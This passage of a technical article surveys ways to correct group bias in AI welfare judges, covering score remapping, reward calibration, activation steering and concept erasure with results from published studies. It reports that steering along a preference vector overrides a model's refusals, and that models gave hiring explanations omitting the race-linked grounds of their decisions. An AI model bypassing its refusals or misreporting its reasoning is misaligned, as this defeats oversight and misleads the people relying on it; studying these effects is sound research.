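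One solution is to split the plan by group, have the judge score each part, remap each score with that group's function, and combine the results. They have to be combined as lives, not as scores. Each part here has a remapped score of ln 10, or 2.30. Adding the two scores gives 4.61, which corresponds to 100 lives. Converting each score back to 10 lives, adding the lives, and taking the logarithm gives the correct score of ln 20, or 3.00. For a target other than parity, the developers multiply the B lives by R* before adding.

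Splitting works only if the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its parts. A judge might score a plan higher for reaching both groups, or lower for helping one and neglecting the other. Scoring the parts separately removes that adjustment, whether it was a defect or a reasonable concern for fairness. Plans that save some people at the expense of others are even harder to handle, because a curve fitted to lives saved provides no information about how to score lives lost.

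Groups also overlap. A patient may be Nigerian, Christian and female, and the judge may respond to each attribute. Adding separate corrections assumes that these responses don't interact. Fitting a correction for each combination avoids this assumption, but eleven countries, two sexes and five religions already make 110 combinations.

One of the two methods in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is a similar remap for judges of chatbots, whose scores on a scale of 1 to 5 often differ from people's by half a point or more. It fits a separate intercept, slope and spread for each combination of judge and scoring rubric, using perhaps 50 to 100 answers that people have rated. At that rate, 110 combinations of groups would need between 5,500 and 11,000 rated outcomes. The method reduces the number of ratings needed by pulling each estimate towards the average across rubrics. Doing the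 same across groups would help with those that appear in few outcomes, but it would under-correct a group that the judge treats unusually badly. Since people can have group preferences of their own, a developer correcting a welfare judge would fit towards scores computed from the target rate instead of human ratings.

None of these methods can recover differences between outcomes that the judge scored the same. For example, a judge that grades from 1 to 10 may give a score of 10 to both 1,000 and 10,000 lives in group B. Each group's function maps equal scores to equal scores, so remapping the score alone can't separate the two.

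### Post-hoc reward calibration

So far the developers have needed outcomes for which they know the right answer, or at least the number of lives. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a way to estimate a bias from the scores themselves. Their main case was length, because reward models of that period tended to score longer answers higher whether or not they were better. They assume that

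score = true quality + bias(trait)

where the trait is anything measurable about an answer, such as its length in characters. They also assume that the bias changes smoothly with the trait, that there are enough answers of every length, and that true quality is on average unrelated to length. The last assumption does most of the work. If longer answers are no better on average, any tendency for their scores to rise with length must be bias, and one can estimate it without knowing which answers are good.

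The estimate uses locally weighted regression. To find the trend at 1,000 characters, the method takes the one-third of answers closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, fits a straight line of score against length, and takes the line's value at 1,000. It does this for every length in the data. It then repeats the fit three times with less weight on answers far from the curve, so that a few outlying scores don't distort it. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at that answer's length. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

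Huang and colleagues first tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, fell from an average of 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points across 33 reward models, and by 3.1 when the researchers also deducted a fixed penalty per character. The method lowered the accuracy of five models, by at most one percentage point.

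These gains partly reflect the benchmark. Always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, so a method that marks down long answers starts with an advantage, as the researchers noticed. When they multiplied the subtracted curve by a constant γ, average accuracy was highest at γ = 1.4, which removes more than the whole measured trend. So length did carry information about quality on this benchmark, contrary to the assumption.

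The method also worked on a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them. The researchers converted GPT-4's preference probabilities into score gaps, predicted each gap from the difference in length, and subtracted the prediction. The same method could remap the scores of a welfare judge that answers "A" or "B".

They then trained on the corrected rewards. Two chatbots, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, had each written five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions. For every instruction, the answers with the highest and lowest rewards became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on such pairs without scoring new answers during training. In all four combinations of chatbot and reward model, the correction raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Answers became 15% to 24% shorter,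 but the win rate adjusts for length, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Later tests of the method

Later work has been less favourable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also fitted the relation between length and reward, and presents its results with the caution that a shorter answer isn't always better. The most informative test is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which applied Huang and colleagues' method to five reward models, four of them recent. A separate paper by Lamparth and colleagues reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

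A small chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But the reward model only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All four recent models now favoured shorter answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. The share of selected answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model.

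Some prompts can attract both longer answers and higher scores. In a curve fitted across all prompts, this looks like a length bias, although it doesn't affect any choice between answers to the same prompt. The same problem can arise with a welfare judge. If tasks about epidemics tend to mention group B and receive high scores, a correction fitted across all tasks will lower the scores of B outcomes even when the judge treats the groups equally within each task. The agent chooses between plans for the same task, so developers should fit the correction to differences within tasks.

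The researchers left γ at 1 throughout. Huang and colleagues had introduced it for prompts where length matters, so a better setting might eliminate some of the failures. Even so, the pooled correlation did not show which models would get worse.

### Subtracting a trait that matters

When the trait is a group label, there is no curve to smooth, so Huang and colleagues' method amounts to subtracting each group's average score. Suppose the developers collect outcomes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in each group of the running example. The average score is 3.45 for A and 4.36 for B, so they subtract the difference, 0.91, from every B score. A and B lives then count equally at about 32 lives, but one B life still counts as two A lives, and 1,000 B lives count as 500 A lives. This error of a factor of two remains at each end because the method ignores the slope.

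The error is much larger if the groups' outcomes really differ. Suppose aid is cheaper in B, so the plans there save 100, 1,000 or 10,000 lives while the plans in A save 1, 10 or 100. B's average score is now 4.82 higher than A's, mostly because its plans save more people. Subtracting the whole difference makes 100 B lives count for less than two A lives. The method removes a real difference in welfare along with the bias because it assumes that true quality is unrelated to the group.

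Controlling for the number of lives would fix this case, but not cases where the group itself affects how much good an outcome does. If people in B are poorer, a gift of $100 probably does more for them, so a higher score is correct. If people in B have fewer years left to live, a developer who counts life-years will want to keep part of the difference in scores.

Much of the trend in a score can be legitimate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes mathematics training in which a model's score for an answer is turned into a reward. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for answers that ran to the length limit. Accuracy fell slightly further, from 0.92 to 0.14, so much of the trend reflected real differences in correctness rather than a bias against length. Training at four strengths of correction, from none to full, changed answer length by −35%, −4%,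 +13% and +34%. The best strength for keeping length unchanged lay between none and full, and the researchers could find it only by training at several strengths.

γ provides a partial subtraction of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish between a correction that removes too much of the right thing, which reducing its strength solves, and one that removes something informative about quality, which reducing its strength generally does not solve. For a welfare judge, handling the second case means identifying the reason for a group difference, such as income or life expectancy, and stating it in the description or including it in the fitted curve. Choosing γ by eye would amount to setting a target rate without stating it.

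### Post-processing in fairness research

Research on algorithmic fairness has long used such corrections, called post-processing, usually for decisions such as hiring or lending. The simplest sets a different cut-off for each group. A bank might lend to applicants who score above 600 in one group and above 580 in another. This has the same effect as adding 20 points to every score in the second group, so it is an offset-only remap. It may be enough for a bank that only accepts or refuses applicants, because only scores near the cut-off affect the decision. An agent in training responds to the whole range of scores, so an error in the slope also affects what it learns.

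Quantile matching goes further and replaces each score with the score at the same rank in a reference group. If A is the reference, B's median outcome gets A's median score. When both groups have outcomes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, this produces exact parity at those quantities in the running example, without assuming a logarithmic curve. But when A's plans save 1 to 100 lives and B's save 100 to 10,000, it makes 100 B lives count the same as one A life. Some people defend equal distributions in hiring because they think groups should be selected at equal rates. In welfare judgments, equal distributions would mean that the best plan for each group always gets the same score, however many people each one saves.

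A newer approach is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018. It requires a model's probabilities to match how often outcomes occur within many overlapping groups at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For each group and each band of confidence, the paper compares the judge's average probability with how often people preferred the first answer. It defines the judge's bias for a group as the largest gap across the bands. Checking each band separately can catch errors that vary with the score, which a single offset per group would miss.

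A judge can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about a particular group. The paper's theory gives the example of a judge that answers 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated on average. Under the paper's formula, if the group makes up a tenth of the cases, this judge can be off by 50 percentage points within it. The correction can reduce the bias for groups nobody has named, provided that the information it receives about each text captures either the group or the judge's errors. If the group is named, that condition is unnecessary, and the bound on the bias depends on how closely the correction meets its own requirement and on the size of the group. With a single confidence band, the bound is roughly ten times looser for a group that makes up 1% of cases than for the whole population.

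On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced bias for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions overall. The biases tested concerned the answers' order, their length, and which company's model wrote them, so it is an inference that the method would also work on preferences between groups of people. The method corrects a judge towards what people chose, so if those people valued one group's lives above another's, a perfectly calibrated judge would too. To aim at a target exchange rate instead, developers would have to label each pair of outcomes with the one that the target rate ranks higher, which again requires knowing who is affected and how many.

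## How does steering change a judgment inside the model?

Steering changes the judge's activations before the judge produces a score. Developers first have to find a direction in activation space that corresponds to what they want to change. They then decide how to alter the activations along that direction, at which layer, on which tokens and how strongly.

### Finding a direction

The most common method subtracts one average from another. The developers write two sets of texts that differ in one concept, such as outcomes for people in country Y and the same outcomes for people in country X. They run the judge on all of them and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is

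v = (average activation for country Y) − (average activation for country X)

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use the activations at the last token of each text. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) average the activations over every token to find directions for race and gender. Either way, the two sets should otherwise match, or v will also pick up their other differences.

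Another method fits a linear probe, which predicts a quantity by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and adding up the results. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and estimated a utility for each task much as Mazeika and colleagues do for outcomes. They then used 4,000 tasks to find weights w and a constant b that make

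w · h + b

as close as possible to each task's utility, where h is the activation at the end of the prompt. On tasks outside the fit, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities. Since w has one weight for each number in the activation, it is also a direction, and the researchers call it a preference vector.

If the texts come in pairs, developers can instead subtract the activations within each pair and find the axis along which the differences vary most. They still have to check which end of that axis represents more of the concept.

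Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023 with vectors made from a single pair of prompts, and later work averaged over many pairs. In the same year, Zou and colleagues used the main axis of differences and called their approach representation engineering. Erasure is older, and by 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues had removed attributes such as gender from models' representations of text. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, gave an exact formula that makes the groups' average activations identical, so no linear probe can tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks note that such methods mainly suited models that summarise a text in one list of numbers. A judge that processes text token by token has many lists, and developers seldom have a label for each token.

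### Layer, tokens and strength

Bigelow and colleagues report that steering usually works at only a few layers. These may not be the layers where a probe predicts best. In Gilg and colleagues' tests, steering had its largest effect at layer 23, while probes generalised best at layer 32. This may be because by layer 32 the model has already copied what it needs from the tasks' tokens to later ones, so changing the tasks' tokens has little effect.

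The choice of tokens determines whether steering can change an exchange rate. If developers add the same vector to every token, and the judge responds equally for both groups, both scores move by the same amount and the rate does not change. Gilg and colleagues add the vector to the tokens that describe one task and subtract it from the tokens that describe the other. A welfare judge would need similarly targeted steering, applied only to the words about group B.

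Steering may have an advantage over score remapping for a plan that helps both groups, because it can act on the clause about B and leave the clause about A alone, while a remap can only adjust one score for the whole plan. The separation is imperfect because each layer mixes information between tokens, so the words after a mention of B soon carry some information about B too.

A steering vector of a given length can affect models very differently because their activations differ in length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined layers where a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector of length 5 would strongly affect Llama and hardly affect Gemma. Researchers therefore often state strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Gilg and colleagues, for example, report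 results for strengths up to 6%. The same fraction can still affect models differently. To keep side effects similar across models, Sadeghi and Becker had to steer Gemma with a tenth of the fraction they used for the others.

### Four ways to change an activation

In the formulas below, h is an activation before steering, h′ is the same activation after steering, and v is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Because v has length 1, h · v is the projection of h along v.

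Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + αv

A positive strength α adds more of the concept and a negative one takes some away. Removal, the simplest form of erasure, subtracts whatever lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks apply to race and gender, moves the projection to a chosen value m instead of zero:

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

They set m to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, though the formula works with any value. Suppose the average projection is 2 for texts about group A and 6 for texts about group B, so the midpoint is 4. The table shows what happens to one text from each group.

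| Operation | Projection of the A text | Projection of the B text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7 |
| Addition with α = −4, on the B text only | 1.5 | 3 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |
| Affine concept editing | 4 | 4 |

Addition preserves the differences among texts about B, while removal and affine editing give every text the same projection. The latter two don't need a label for the group, so developers can apply them to every token, as Karvonen and Marks do at every layer. Affine editing sets the projection to 4, which lies between the groups, while removal sets it to 0, which may be unlike anything the model computes for a normal text. In preliminary tests, removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers chose affine editing.

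Matching the groups along v can leave them different in other directions. Karvonen and Marks divide each entry of the difference between the groups' averages by that entry's standard deviation, because this did less harm to Gemma-3's general knowledge. The adjusted vector no longer points exactly along the original difference. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.9, removing everything along the adjusted vector would leave 44% of the original difference's length, which later layers could still use.

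The fourth operation uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into thousands of features, few of them active at once. It has an encoder E that computes the features and a decoder D that rebuilds the activation from them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use it in three steps:

1. Compute the features, z = E(h).
2. Set the chosen features to zero, which gives z′.
3. Replace the activation with h′ = D(z′).

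To choose the features, they had a language model write 500 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same words, but one was formatted with headings and bullet points and the other was in plain text. They favoured features that were more active on the formatted answers by a large and consistent margin, and kept the top ten across the first ten layers of the model.

Rebuilding the activation is never exact, and in those ten layers, rebuilding alone changed a reward model's score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. If every score changed by the same amount, this would be harmless, because only the gaps between scores matter. But if the error is larger for one group, it shifts the exchange rate. Developers can avoid most of this error by adding to the original activation only the difference made by switching off the features, h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z).

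### Three things to steer

Karvonen and Marks steer the model's representation of who is affected. If the edit removed every trace of the group, the judge would give the same score to N lives in either group, for any N. This parity would correct both the slope and the offset without anyone having to measure them. But complete erasure can't produce any rate other than parity, and it also prevents legitimate uses of the group, such as inferring people's income when the description doesn't state it.

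Changing the size of the edit could in principle produce other exchange rates. If the judge's preference for B is proportional to the difference in projection, moving each text halfway to the midpoint halves the logarithm of the rate, so 4.95 A lives per B life would become about 2.2. Reaching 0.8 would require moving the texts past the midpoint, until texts about B looked slightly more like A texts than the A texts themselves did. This is a strange way to express a target based on life-years, and nobody could be sure what else the judge would infer from it.

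Steering the representation of how good an outcome is avoids this problem. The judge still represents the people as being in country Y, and developers raise or lower the value it attaches to the outcome. They can target any rate because they choose the steering strength. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is the closest published example. When a prompt gives the model an evil persona, the vector's readings for harmful and harmless tasks switch order, but those of a probe on a separate text encoder do not. This suggests that the vector tracks the model's evaluation of a task and not just the task's content.

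However, the researchers fitted the preference vector to a model's task choices, so using it for judgments of how well people fare is an extrapolation. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it overrides the model's refusal of harmful requests. Steering meant to change how much a judge values a group might therefore also change how readily it accepts a claim about that group.

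The remaining possibility is to steer against a bias that shifts scores for reasons unrelated to welfare. *SteerRM* targets a preference for formatted answers. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) targets judges' preference for their own writing, and its steering vectors reversed up to 97% of the cases of self-preference that a panel of other models considered unjustified. Removing such a bias would change the exchange rate only if the trait were more common in reports about one group, for example if reports about B were better formatted. Even then, the judge's valuation of the group itself would remain.

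### How strong should the push be?

The following calculation is an illustration and assumes that developers have a direction for how good an outcome is. Suppose they add αv to the tokens about group B. For small α, the judge's utility for the outcome changes roughly in proportion:

U_B′ ≈ U_B + kα

The sensitivity k is the change in utility per unit of strength. They can measure it by steering with a small α and dividing the resulting change by α. To lower B's utility by a gap g, they need kα = −g, so

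α = −g/k

In the running example, the gap at one life is 1.6, so if k is 0.4, the developers need α = −4. For a target of 0.8 A lives per B life, B has to end up 0.22 below A, so its score must fall by 1.82 and α is about −4.6. If the developers used k = 0.4 but its true value were 0.5, a strength of −4 would lower B's score by 2 and make one B life worth 0.67 A lives instead of one.

Steering the two groups in opposite directions splits the correction between them. With the same k for each group, steering B by −2 and A by +2 closes the gap of 1.6. This also raises A's scores relative to any unsteered third group, so with many groups it may be simpler to choose one as the reference and adjust the others towards it.

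If k is the same for any number of lives, this moves B's offset but not its slope. It therefore fails in the same way as subtracting 1.6 from every B score, which leaves 100 B lives worth only 40 A lives. Parity at every quantity would need a different strength for each outcome:

α(N) = −4 + 0.5 ln N

This gives −4 for one life, −1.7 for 100 lives, and +0.6 for 10,000. Someone would have to extract the number of people from each description before the judge reads it, and once they have that number, a score remap does the same job more simply.

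The best evidence for a constant k comes from Bigelow and colleagues, though they didn't study lives. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona such as a psychopath. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that matched the persona, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer, as a sum:

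log-odds = effect of steering + starting tendency + evidence from the examples

The effect of steering was proportional to its strength and didn't depend on the number of examples in the prompt. At steering strengths not used to fit the model, the fitted model's predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the observed ones. If the number of lives in a description acts like the number of examples in a prompt, steering will shift a judge's offset without changing its slope. This is an inference, because more examples strengthen the evidence for an answer, whereas more lives make an outcome better.

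The sum applies to log-odds, not probabilities. A shift of 1.6 in log-odds takes a judge from 50% to 83% but from 95% only to 99%, so developers who measure k on probabilities will get a different value for every pair. Sensitivity to steering can also vary for other reasons. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, pushing its value down controlled the choice but pushing it up had little effect, perhaps because the model already valued most of those tasks highly. A judge might similarly respond less to a positive push on 10,000 lives than on one life. Steering would then change the slope by an unintended amount, which developers could detect only by measuring at several quantities.

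### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept accurately isn't necessarily a good one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The concept raises the first by 1, and something unrelated, such as the length of the text, adds the same random amount to both. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0). The best probe is close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the random amount. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

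Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models with a series of directions that runs from something close to the best probe to the plain difference of averages, Δμ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for that variation, as a probe does. When λ is large, the correction disappears and the result points along Δμ. For each direction, the researchers measured how well it distinguished true answers from false ones, or positive reviews from negative ones. They also measured how far steering along it shifted the model's preference between such answers or words.

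Stronger steering has more effect on everything, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that produced side effects of the same size. They measured side effects as the average KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, they found the same result in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ, but for sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ. A direction between the two steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than Δμ, but when the same texts were used for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

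Most of the pattern can be explained by a simple approximation in which only the part of the push along Δμ affects the judgment. A direction's effect relative to that of Δμ is then the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by how much harder one can push along that direction for the same side effect. Directions near the probe end had cosines between 0.25 and 0.46, and the researchers could push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as hard, the predicted effect is 38% of that of Δμ. Such a direction has a small k in the strength rule above, so it needs a large α and disturbs the judge more for the same correction.

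The study covers simple concepts and probes computed from a formula rather than trained step by step, so it doesn't show that preference vectors steer badly. Gilg and colleagues used a probe's weights as their vector, and it steers Gemma-3-27B well. Their probe for Qwen-3.5-122B predicted utilities more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering along it had no comparable effect. Developers therefore need to measure k directly instead of inferring it from a probe's accuracy. They can also try the difference between average activations for highly rated and poorly rated outcomes as a steering vector, which takes little extra work once they have fitted the utilities.

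### Why strong steering damages a judge

The strength rule treats the judge's response as a straight line, which is accurate only for small pushes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength across a wide range in two models with seven to nine billion parameters. The log-odds of the answer they were steering towards rose roughly in a straight line at first, then bent and flattened. The models' ability to produce a coherent answer to the question was highest near zero strength and fell as the push grew in either direction. (The paper calls this ability "utility", which has nothing to do with the utilities of outcomes.)

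Their explanation is that training leaves a model's activations concentrated in a small region of activation space, and the later layers have learned to process only what lies in or near it. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. They represent this with a factor D, which is close to 1 for small pushes and falls towards 0 for large ones:

log-odds = (steering effect + original evidence) × D + constant

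In most tests, the formula explains more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves. But it contains as many as nine adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The researchers present the region itself as an assumption.

If the formula holds for a welfare judge, strong steering would also distort the slope, because D multiplies the judge's original evidence as well as the push. Suppose a strength of −4 makes one B life count as much as one A life, but D has fallen to 0.8. The slope for B then drops from 0.8 to 0.64, so 100 B lives count as only 19 A lives instead of 40. Two weaker pushes in opposite directions, one on each group, might reduce this distortion.

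When steering damages a chatbot, its sentences turn into nonsense, but a damaged reward model still returns a number, so the damage is harder to notice. If a judge answers "A" or "B", developers can check whether the two probabilities still add up to nearly 1, which is much the same way Xu, Wu and colleagues measure coherence. For either kind of judge, they can test comparisons that the correction should not change, such as 10 lives against 100 in the same group. If the judge gets more of these wrong after steering, the steering is too strong, even if the exchange rate at one life matches the target exactly.

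## Does erasing a judge's representation of a group remove the bias?

Erasure is appealing because a judge that cannot distinguish two groups has to value them equally, so nobody needs to measure its exchange rate first. Most of the evidence on whether erasure works comes from hiring decisions. In one study it nearly eliminated the gap between groups, but in another it only partly reduced the gap and often failed on new prompts. These results are only indirect evidence about welfare judges.

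### Biases that return with realistic detail

Earlier audits had found that telling a language model not to discriminate removes nearly all race and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked this with 111 résumés of IT workers. They gave each résumé names suggesting a Black or White, male or female candidate, and had the model answer yes or no to whether the candidate should be interviewed. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fairness. In each of the four open models tested, the racial gap in interview rates was at most 2 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions.

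The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11.6 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The biases favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, and details from Palantir for a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

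Part of this growth occurs because the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with the simple prompts, which left little room for a gap. Adding the details cut Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%. Its racial gap grew about threefold in log-odds, from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with sixfold in percentage points. But Gemma-3 12B went from slightly favouring White candidates in the simple test to favouring Black candidates by 10 points in the realistic one, so the details did change its behaviour. Tests of a welfare judge should include close calls, because a group preference can go undetected when the judge is nearly certain of every answer.

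Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable racial bias in the commercial models with this prompt, although GPT-4o has an average gap of nearly 4 points in their table. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of 7 to 8 points appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

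The reasoning never revealed the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and found no such mention there either. In one case, Claude accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". It mentioned the résumé's format and the candidate's military background in both explanations, but treated them as reasons for rejection only in Baker's. A welfare judge's explanations could be just as uninformative, so to check for bias, developers would have to compare its verdicts on descriptions that differ only in the group.

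### What the edit achieved, and its costs

Karvonen and Marks used a separate synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios to find directions for race and gender. They then used affine concept editing to move every résumé's representation to the midpoint between the groups. The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from their published data. A positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates.

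| Model | Racial gap, simple prompt | Racial gap, Meta details | Same, after the edit | Acceptance rate with Meta details, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |

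The researchers report that the remaining race and gender gaps in all their settings were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures are averages, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral's four racial gaps after the edit ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 3.2 in favour of White candidates. Under one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's gender gap from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With 222 decisions per group, some of this variation is probably noise. Every test of the edit also included an anti-bias instruction, so the results show only their combined effect.

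The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, negligibly for two models and noticeably for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, plain removal worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but not on the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations make it more sensitive.

In the simple setting, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. The researchers attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, which accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates before the edit and about 33% of each afterwards, but not Gemma-3 12B, which went from 48% and 59% to 67% for both groups. Closing the gap alone would have left Gemma's rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit also made the model more lenient towards everyone. Developers who edit a welfare judge this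 way would need to check that such a rise was the same for both groups.

The most encouraging result came from résumés with no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B and Mistral favoured the historically Black universities by 7.6 points. The edit, built from names, reduced this to 1.0 point for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma-3 12B, now in favour of the mostly White universities. Because the edit worked with a race direction taken from unrelated texts, the result suggests that the models were responding to race rather than to differences in the colleges' prestige or subjects.

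### Less successful attempts

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported weaker results with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided on university admissions and job offers for applicants whose names suggested one of four races. Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace that carries race, meaning a set of many directions rather than a single one. Copying the subspace's contents from one applicant's activation to another's had to change the decision just as swapping their names would. For Gemma, copying the best subspace had this effect in up to 85% of test cases. That subspace had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the activation's 2,048.

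They then replaced the contents of this subspace with an average over all races, at one layer and only at the last token. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decision across the four races for each set of qualifications, averaged over applicants, on a scale from 0 to 50. For Gemma, bias fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. In admissions, the bias also reversed direction. Gemma admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 58% of White and 63% of Black applicants after it.

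Removing the subspace altogether reduced the measure to 2.6 in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect, so the rejections probably came from the size of the edit. A single fairness score can therefore be misleading, because a model that rejects every applicant scores a perfect 0. For LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

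Editing the race subspace found in admissions also cut Gemma's bias in hiring by 63%. But when the researchers presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list, the edit reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When they stated each applicant's race, the edit reduced bias from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the whole activation with an average did almost as well, so there is little reason to attribute the drop to the race subspace.

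Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and extracted their directions from a different dataset partly to test for them. They also used larger models and edited far fewer dimensions, but did so at every layer and token. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which explains the better transfer.

Transfer can also fail between models. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted gender directions from eight models by asking which gender a sentence described, then removed each text's projection onto the direction at one layer. Their bias score, based on the difference between the probabilities of female and male answers, fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. Many of the sentences really did indicate a gender, so the score mostly measures how well the edit hides gender, and a fair model could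 score badly.

When the task changed to filling in a missing pronoun, most sentences had projections on the female side even when Qwen-1.8B favoured "he", so the edit under-corrected the sentences where the model leaned male. A stronger edit didn't help, but re-centring the activations on their average over a third of the new sentences did, because the neutral point had moved with the task. A midpoint measured on news reports might likewise be wrong for the plans an agent writes, though if the edit puts both groups at the same wrong point, the error may affect them equally.

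In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) covered more kinds of bias. They added a direction that points from stereotyped answers to less stereotyped ones, rather than erasing the group's representation. They built eight such vectors for Mistral 7B, including ones for age, disability, nationality and religion, each from 300 pairs of answers. On BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, average accuracy rose from 52% to 65%. Age improved most, from 41% to 67%. Religion rose only from 51% to 58%, a smaller gain than from simply instructing the model to be fair, and its score on a second benchmark fell. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by 3.9 points.

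The right answer to many BBQ questions is that nobody can tell. When asked which of two men was driving a speeding car, the unsteered model chose the man with a Chinese surname, while the steered model declined to choose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the steered model abstaining more often, which would not help a welfare judge that has to choose between two plans.

### Hiring bias in newer models

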